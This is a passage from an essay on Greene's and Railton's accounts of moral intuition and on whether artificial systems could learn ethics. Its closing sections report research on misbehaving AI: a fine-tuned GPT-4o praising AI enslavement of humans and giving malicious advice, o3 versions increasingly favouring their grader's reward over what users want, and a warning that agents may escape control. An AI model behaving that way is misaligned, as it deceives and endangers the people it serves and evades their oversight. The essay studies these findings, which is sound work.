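These results count against any theory that explains the verdicts by force alone. They also fit poorly with the idea that the feeling attaches to a type of action, as a habit does. In Study 1, the verdicts changed even though the gesture and the number of deaths stayed the same. To tell whether a death is a means, a person has to represent how the plan works, and a stored dislike of waving or beckoning contains no such representation. This is some evidence that a causal model contributes to the judgment.

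This result is weaker evidence for Railton's model in particular. McHugh and colleagues note in a footnote that his general account would survive even if the gesture made no difference, because he claims only that people model the situation, the agent, the action and the outcome. They are right, but a theory that fits either result gains little support from the one they found. Almost any feature that influences people's judgments could be added to a causal-evaluative model afterwards. Greene's theory is similarly flexible. Its defenders can say that killing someone as a means is more upsetting, and the team did not measure emotion.

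Railton's account could still be tested. If people judge an act by what it reveals about the agent, learning more about the agent's motives should change their verdicts, even when the harm's role as a means or a side effect stays the same. If the model behind these judgments comes from experience, people with different social histories should also disagree in predictable ways. Study 2 found that people who would trust someone who acted were more likely to favour acting, but its design cannot show whether the trust led to the verdict or followed from it.

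### Greene's reading of Footbridge

Greene thinks the reluctance to push is a good habit misfiring in an unusual case. People learn from their own and others' experience that violence hurts the victim and gets the attacker punished, so violent acts come to feel bad. Greene adds that the brain circuits behind this reaction appear to be the ones that stop a rat from pressing a lever that has given it a shock. Violence nearly always ends badly, but in Footbridge the push has, by stipulation, the best possible result. The bad feeling persists anyway, just as the well-fed rat in the devaluation experiment keeps pressing for food it doesn't want. Greene's title, *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, refers to an imagined rat philosopher who explains that it presses out of duty.

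Greene and Railton interpret some of the same brain research differently. Cases like Footbridge produce more activity in regions that handle emotion, and also in the default mode network, which people use to imagine situations and other minds. When Amit and Greene gave participants a task that interfered with visualizing, more of them approved of sacrificing one person for five. This result fits both interpretations. Greene thinks that picturing the act vividly triggers an automatic emotional response against it. Railton suggests that the task disrupted a deeper simulation of the act, so people simply compared the number of lives.

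In McHugh and colleagues' full model for Study 2, people who did better on a test of cognitive reflection were slightly less likely to approve of the sacrifice, whereas Greene's theory would lead us to expect them to approve more often. People who said they preferred to think intuitively were also slightly less likely to approve, so neither result supports a firm conclusion.

Greene accepts that Bus shows people respond to more than force and intention, but he replies that context-sensitive feelings still depend on past reinforcement and will mislead people in cases unlike those they learned from. He calls intuitions about odd hypothetical cases "right answers to the wrong questions". Railton's explanation of Footbridge is surprisingly close to this. If the intuition is mainly about what sort of person would push, it may be accurate about character without showing whether pushing is right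 in this case.

By the end of one term, 56% of Railton's students said one should push the man. Railton doesn't claim that they were right or wrong. He argues that a student who reached this conclusion, but still felt that their reluctance to push came from more than habit, might be correct about its source. Most human goods, such as friendship and mutual respect, depend on people's attitudes as well as their acts. A society of people who could easily push might be worse to live in, even if pushing would be the better act in this case.

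### Good data and good training

Greene holds that an intuition is reliable only if the learner had good data and good training. Good data means experience representative of the cases the learner will have to judge, and good training means feedback that rewards what is actually valuable. Someone who learns to fish in the Caribbean may do well in the Mediterranean but badly at ice fishing in Manitoba, because their experience doesn't represent the new task. An instructor who doesn't know which fish are worth catching will train people badly wherever they fish.

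Greene thinks we lack the experience to trust our intuition about Footbridge, since nobody grows up in a world where shoving people off bridges saves lives. With public moral controversies, the problem is mostly poor feedback. People get fairly sound feedback when they learn not to lie, steal or hit, because these rules help a group to cooperate. On abortion, capital punishment or climate change, a person may learn mainly which opinions their neighbours reward. When two groups have opposite intuitions about the same question, at least one is wrong, and more experience of the same kind may only make both more confident.

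Greene makes the point with a new version of Railton's lawyer story. The defendant belongs to a disadvantaged minority, and in the original the lawyer wins partly by alerting the jury to the danger of racial bias. In Greene's version, she faces a prosecutor who reads people even better than she does. The prosecutor subtly stirs the jurors' prejudices and obscures the evidence just enough for those prejudices to take over, and the jury convicts an innocent man. Both lawyers are superbly attuned to the jury. Their skill is in moving people, and it looks like moral insight in Railton's story because he put it on the side of justice.

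This is a strong objection to the story, but a weaker one to Railton's considered view. In a section of the 2014 article headed "Limitations" (pages 845–846), he admits that biased experience produces biased intuitions. There he also compares intuition to perception and, according to Greene, identifies racism as a critical failing of affective intuition. In *Moral Learning* he adds that every learning environment has its biases, and recommends that people compare their intuitions and try to work out their origins. Greene calls the disagreement one of emphasis. He thinks moral philosophy should mainly resolve disputes, so the cases in which intuitions fail matter most to him.

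Railton also gives an example of intuition correcting a prejudice. Greene reports that, on pages 850–851, Railton suggests many Americans changed their minds about same-sex marriage largely through feeling, as they came to know relatives, friends and co-workers who would once have stayed in the closet. Greene finds this very plausible but thinks the case may be unusual, because gay people are often born into hostile families, whereas a White couple with strong racial biases will not unexpectedly have a Black child. If Greene is right, the example supports both of them, since people can unlearn a prejudice through feeling when they keep meeting evidence against it, but segregation can keep that evidence from them for generations.

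### Intuitions as premises in philosophy

In *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* (*Australasian Journal of Philosophy*), Adam Gjesdal raises a similar worry about his fellow philosophers. He groups Railton with James Woodward and John Allman, who also trace moral intuitions to sophisticated learning, and calls their defence the "rational learning strategy". Gjesdal accepts that the learning is sophisticated but denies that this entitles philosophers to use an intuition in an argument without giving reasons to trust it.

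This seems right. Even a mechanism that learns well depends on what it had to learn from, so showing that it learns well doesn't show that a particular result is reliable. Philosophers are especially likely to run into this problem because they like to test theories on cases far from ordinary life. Greene's example is the objection that utilitarianism would permit slavery if slavery maximized happiness. He asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half a lifetime in order to own one for the other half. If nobody would, a world in which slavery maximizes happiness is so unlike the real one that feelings about real slavery are a poor guide to it.

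Railton can agree with much of this, since he wrote in 2014 that intuitions do not "bear upon their sleeves the seal of validity". The remaining dispute is about where the burden of proof lies. If intuition resembles perception, people may rely on it until they find a reason to doubt it. But someone who doubts their eyes can check with a ruler, and there is no similar way to check an intuition about Footbridge. That favours Gjesdal, at least when a philosopher wants to refute a whole theory with one strange case.

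Greene's demand for reasons to trust an intuition can't be met for every moral judgment, because reasons for trusting one usually rest on others. His own view starts from the claim that happiness is good and that more of it is better. He replies that this is a judgment about goals, which isn't tied to any type of action and so can't be a misfiring habit of action. This exempts the claim from his objection to the Footbridge intuition, but it still needs support. A more modest demand would be to show that people have had relevant experience and honest feedback. The unease about Julie and Mark might meet that demand, since people know a good deal about families, while a verdict on Footbridge would have more trouble meeting it.

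Hutton (2025), in *Unreliable emotions and ethical knowledge*, argues that people can form reliable beliefs from unreliable emotions by learning to notice when an emotion is misplaced. He says that when a moderately virtuous person has a misplaced moral emotion, warning signs often come with it, such as discomfort about the emotion, doubt, a bad mood or other people's reactions. Someone who notices these signs can avoid turning many misplaced emotions into false beliefs. This skill would help a juror who felt uneasy about being afraid of the defendant. It would help less if the whole jury shared the fear, because the other jurors' reactions would not signal that anything was wrong.

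## Could artificial systems learn ethics in this way?

If people acquire moral intuitions by learning from experience, perhaps artificial systems could too. Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that they could. He begins by noting that artificial systems increasingly pilot vehicles, care for patients at home and help decide whom to hire or fire, jobs that people would not ordinarily give to someone with no ethical sense. He thinks these systems need *ethical sensitivity*, a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of situations, agents, actions and outcomes and to respond to them appropriately.

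One way to supply it would be to program in ethical rules. In the first of his Uehiro Lectures at Oxford, Railton (2022) explained why he doubts this would work. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A home robot that let its owner drive to work would expose her to the risk of an accident, but locking her in to prevent this would also harm her. Better rules would not remove the difficulty, because a system must still notice when a rule applies and work out what would count as following it. Railton compares having such rules to having a Finnish grammar book, which would not enable him to speak Finnish.

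Another way would be to have each system do whatever its user prefers. Railton rejected this in a podcast interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology (Perry, 2020, *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems*). Suppose a system that looks after an elderly man detects a worrying vital sign, and he doesn't want his doctor to know. Railton wants the system to be able to consider whether keeping the secret is really in the man's interest. Railton also fears that systems with no capacity to object would be "very willing servants" of malicious people.

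### The argument of the 2020 chapter

Railton's alternative is to let the systems learn. His case has five steps:

1. Children acquire ethical sensitivity largely through general-purpose learning, which also teaches them about causes, other minds and language.
2. This learning does not depend on anything peculiar to human beings. It takes a great deal of experience, the ability to build predictive models, and a few starting dispositions such as curiosity and trust.
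3. Artificial systems already learn complicated structures from data by fairly generic methods.
4. A system that has to work among people and other artificial agents will do better if it can represent their goals, what harms them and whom they can rely on.
5. So a system might acquire ethical sensitivity in the course of becoming competent, without a separate moral module.

Railton says he is speculating when he suggests that a modest set of starting dispositions is enough even for humans. He writes "Here I have no expertise" about how artificial ethical learning might proceed. His argument is meant to show that such learning is possible, and he offers no design for it.

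For step 1, the chapter cites brain imaging as well as the studies of infants. Reviews of many experiments have found that ethical judgment in general, not only in cases like Footbridge, relies heavily on the default mode network, which also serves memory and imagination. A brain region specialized for moral judgment would have counted against Railton's view, but nobody has found one. These scans of adults don't establish that the moral sense is learned, however, because an innate one could use the same regions.

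The most doubtful move is from step 4 to step 5. Step 4 gives a system a reason to *represent* harms and interests, but ethical sensitivity also requires it to respond to them appropriately. An accurate model of other people doesn't guarantee that response, as the con artist shows. Railton partly concedes this in Perry's interview, where he calls the representations that infants build "quasi-moral". He adds that moral competence no more guarantees good behaviour than competence in a language guarantees honesty.

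### Learning ethics as children learn grammar

Railton's main precedent is language. Linguists used to argue that much of grammar must be innate, because children hear too little speech and get too little instruction to work it out from experience. Railton replies that infants hear an enormous amount of speech and constantly predict what will come next. In their first weeks they begin to separate speech from other noise and to form expectations about its sounds. Because language has structure, a learner that models the structure predicts better than one that only stores examples. Even with an innate grammar, infants would still have to do most of this work, since they would need to find the words in a stream of sound before they could apply the grammar.

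Railton's second example is language software. Engineers spent years writing expert knowledge into programs, but these stalled well below human level. Programs that learned from large bodies of text then did much better, though nobody had given them rules of grammar. Railton suggests that such a program might translate Villon's line "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than the flat "snows of previous years", without feeling any nostalgia. He asks whether programs could use similar methods to learn the ethical structure of human life by observing how people interact.

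The analogy supports the claim that generic learning can find hidden structure, but it is less helpful about what the learner should do with it. A child who learns to talk like everyone around her speaks correctly, more or less by definition, but she may also learn from them to treat people badly. Railton agrees that ethics can't be a matter of sampling opinion, and he points out to Perry that average opinion two or three hundred years ago was very different. He thinks a system should also learn the practices people use to criticize their own moral views, such as asking whether a rule is impartial or whether an arrangement benefits everyone involved.

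This is a reasonable answer, but it makes the task harder. Text and observation contain plenty of moral criticism, but also plenty of prejudice and self-serving argument, and a program could predict all of it accurately without learning to favor the criticism. Railton acknowledges that a learning system with bad data "is going to have a problem". Greene's two conditions for a reliable intuition, good data and good training, therefore apply to machines at least as much as to people.

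### Concern without feeling

In 2014, Railton argued that moral intuition comes from the affective system. In 2020, he said that an artificial system could become ethically sensitive without human-like emotions or experiences. We can reconcile these claims if what affect does is separable from how it feels.

In the earlier argument, affect has functions such as correcting predictions and directing attention, none of which is defined by a feeling. The value V in the learning rule is a number, and a program can raise or lower it without feeling anything. The 2020 chapter accordingly describes affect as a capacity to combine many streams of information and evaluation, and thereby reorient attention, memory, inference and motivation together. Railton suggests engineers might copy this functional design.

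A program in the place of Railton's defence attorney could lower the value it assigned to the meticulous approach, shift its attention to the jurors' faces and try something else, whether or not it felt discouraged.

Sympathy is harder to separate in this way, because in people it both informs and motivates. Someone who winces at another person's pain learns that it hurts and also wants it to stop. Railton would replace sympathy in an artificial system with two abilities. The system would model people's internal states from their behaviour, without "reliving the experience", and it would give their goals weight in its own decisions. In an interview with Devolder (2022), he said, "Concern does not have to mean caring with a warm heart." It could simply mean giving some weight to another agent's utility function, which measures how well things go by that agent's goals.

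He gave her the example of automated fishing boats. If each boat values only its own catch, the fleet will exhaust the fishery, as human fleets do. If each also gives weight to how the others do, the boats can learn to fish sustainably. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there are ten boats, and an extra tonne of fish is worth 10 to the boat that catches it but reduces the value of every boat's future catches by 3. A boat that values only its own catch gains 10 − 3 = 7 and takes the fish, although the other nine lose 27 between them. If the boat multiplies their losses by a weight *w*, the extra tonne is worth 7 − 27*w* to it. That is negative once *w* exceeds about 0.26, so the boat will leave the fish if it gives the others' losses just over a quarter of the weight it gives its own.

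The example supports Railton's claim that concern need not involve emotion. It also exposes a gap in the claim that learning could produce concern. The boats learn how to cooperate, but the weight *w* they give to each other is there from the start, and accurate modelling alone does not set it above zero. Railton himself speaks of programming their utility function. He could reply that all learning needs starting assumptions, as he told Perry, and that infants also seem to begin with some interest in others. But then the ethical result depends heavily on those assumptions, and somebody has to choose them.

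Railton still thinks emotion is relevant to machines. In the same podcast, he said that artificial systems could acquire emotions and that affect plays a pivotal role in making humans and other animals resistant to some kinds of manipulation. He suspected that this was another direction worth developing. He seems to think that a system needs something that serves the same function as affect, and that whether having it feels like anything is a separate question.

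### Default trust and merging traffic

One of the starting dispositions is *default trust*. An infant who refused to trust her eyes until she had proof that they were reliable would never get that proof, because she would need her eyes to gather it. She has to trust them first and correct her expectations as she goes. Railton thinks the same holds for trusting other people. A child who trusted nobody without evidence would miss the experiences that show whom to trust. So infants start out trusting and cooperative, and become more selective.

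Adults who cooperate with strangers also have to take the first step without knowing whether the strangers will reciprocate. Game theorists have shown that a disposition to cooperate first and then reciprocate can spread through a population and hold out against opportunists. Railton regards language as the great achievement of such dispositions, because talking to strangers is worthwhile only if enough of them are sincere and trying to help.

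In his third Uehiro lecture, Railton (2022) applied this to self-driving cars. A car joining a motorway sees a gap open in front of another vehicle. The other driver may be letting it in, or may just be slow to accelerate. To merge safely, the car has to estimate the driver's intentions and signal its own. Railton reported that in simulations, cars that attributed goals to other vehicles merged better than cars that only calculated trajectories. Programs had beaten the best human players at chess and Go without modelling their opponents' psychology, but those games have a fixed board and a limited set of moves.

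Railton thinks the successful car would be what he calls a *reasonable* agent, one that takes account of others' interests as people hope a moral agent would, rather than merely pursuing its own advantage. The example doesn't quite establish this, because a purely selfish driver also wants to avoid a collision and will yield when that is the quickest way through. A reasonable agent differs from a selfish one in how it behaves when it could push in without losing anything.

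Railton also imagines people making agreements with artificial agents. If these agents can predict the results of a policy, compare benefits and harms, and keep commitments, people could negotiate terms that constrain both sides for mutual benefit, which he calls social-contract reasoning. People already make similar agreements with governments, companies and universities, which have goals and obligations but no unified consciousness. In the lecture, he described the head of a college who would personally like to sell its oil shares but has to ask what serves the college's interest, which is not the interest of any person on its board.

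Kiener reports in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022* that several audience members, including the philosopher Jeff McMahan, objected that AI systems have no genuine interests, because satisfying an interest makes its owner better off and AI systems have no well-being. Railton conceded that AI systems' interests differ from human ones but insisted that they are genuine, since events can advance or set back a system's objectives. Kiener adds that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it as they trust a friend, who betrays that trust by failing to turn up. Railton agrees that AI systems are not yet accountable in any morally relevant sense.

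These objections limit what "contract" can mean here, but a car doesn't need well-being to merge considerately. A more serious problem is that it is unclear what would make a much more capable agent keep its side of a bargain. Railton answers that humans are more valuable as partners than as "peons or fodder", and that very intelligent machines should be able to see this. But humans would be more valuable as partners only as long as they could contribute something the machines could not get more easily without them.

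### Does general intelligence need ethics?

The chapter's most ambitious claim is that ethical sensitivity and general problem-solving ability develop from the same source. If the two develop together, Railton suggests, removing the ethics would damage the rest of the system, whereas a separate ethics component added to a finished intelligence could be removed without harming it.

Railton's evidence from individuals is psychopathy, which he had already linked to poor learning from bad outcomes. The research he cites in 2020 has also found serious deficits in attention and impulse control, contrary to the popular image of a cool and brilliant manipulator. Psychopaths have trouble sticking to long-term plans and maintaining relationships. He also cites two 2018 studies, one of psychopathic men and the other of adolescent inpatients, that linked psychopathic traits to general intelligence.

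Railton calls this evidence suggestive, and it can't be more than that. Poor impulse control could damage both a person's planning and their treatment of others, without either depending on the other. Or ethical sensitivity might require intelligence, but not the reverse. That would explain why people with less general ability show more psychopathic traits, but it would give no reason to expect a highly intelligent machine to be ethical. The evidence also comes from human brains, in which one learning system handles both fear and social life, whereas an engineer could build a system that foresees its own losses well but gives no weight to anyone else's.

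Railton acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities may be quite intelligent and may do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community of inquirers is different from building one. Machiavellians tend to play trust games in their own interest, which economists call rational, but no known human society plays mainly this way, and the societies that cooperate best depart from it the most. Similarly, self-driving cars will learn to drive safely much faster if their data is pooled than if it is kept private for competitive advantage.

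This is a good argument that a *community* needs cooperative members to learn well. It doesn't follow that each member must cooperate to learn well, since a Machiavellian can use what the others discover. The argument also leaves open how far cooperation extends. One company's cars could share everything with each other and still cut in on everybody else. Humans show the same pattern from an early age. So even if high intelligence requires cooperation with someone, it may not require the impartial concern that Railton treats as central to morality.

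### Language models

Railton wrote the chapter before chatbots were in general use, but he discussed large language models later in *Moral Psychology and Ethical Theory* (Railton 2024), slides for a talk to the Society for Philosophy and Psychology. He took the models as further evidence that general learning can produce wide-ranging competence without built-in modules or principles. But he thought most of them lacked the continuing engagement with a physical and social world that grounds human thought and feeling. He put more weight on experiments in which several artificial agents learn together. In some, agents had developed shared symbols, worked in teams and solved certain problems of sustainable resource use. He called the results a possible "proof of possibility" for norms that emerge without existing institutions. He was not optimistic about the outcome, because corporations and security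 agencies control the most powerful systems.

By March 2026, developers were turning language models into agents that perceive their surroundings and act on goals. In *Living with Artificial Agents*, a lecture given that month at the University of Delaware, Railton (2026) welcomes the promise of better performance but warns that such agents may escape human control. He concludes that they need internal self-regulation that responds to safety and ethics. He still leaves open whether they could learn it from experience, as children seem to.

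Recent experiments on language models bear on this question, although they did not test Railton's theory and the connections drawn here are inferences. *Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Daniel Kilov and colleagues, compared six leading models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. Besides verdicts, the team scored whether each respondent picked out the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them sensibly and noticed when information was missing. On standard ethical vignettes, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. But when the team wrote new cases that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than the people.

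Detecting relevant features is half of Railton's definition of ethical sensitivity, so the second experiment tests it better than the standard vignettes, which already identified those features. Developers have since replaced the models Kilov's team tested, and newer ones may well do better. But vignettes that identify the relevant features are still a poor test of whether a model can detect them. The same is true of trolley problems, which state everything that matters in a few lines.

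In another 2025 paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues studied a model's conduct. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, for instance praising the enslavement of humans by AI or giving malicious advice. The original model gave no such answers. The misbehaviour largely disappeared in a control condition, where the training examples contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it for a computer security class.

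This result is partly encouraging for Railton. The code was the same in both conditions and only its apparent purpose differed, so the model seems to have learned something about the kind of agent who would write it. Railton's students similarly judged trolley cases partly by what the act revealed about the person. The spread from code to unrelated questions also suggests that a model's ethical dispositions are connected. But 6,000 examples, very few compared with GPT-4o's original training, were enough to make its conduct worse. If good conduct can be undone so easily, it can't be as closely tied to general ability as Railton hopes.

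In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts, and training favours whatever scores well. The researchers taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which its behaviour favoured. Later versions favoured what the grader would reward more than earlier versions did.

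Greene's worry that people learn which moral opinions their neighbours reward also applies to machines. During training the reward comes from the grader, and if the grader can't tell a considerate answer from one that merely looks considerate, the prediction error won't reflect the difference. Children also learn to please adults, but their problem is milder because they deal with many people who want different things, and they live with the consequences of how they treat those people. Railton proposes that machines should "grow up socially", which would give them more of that kind of feedback, provided that the people and agents around them could tell when a machine had treated them badly.
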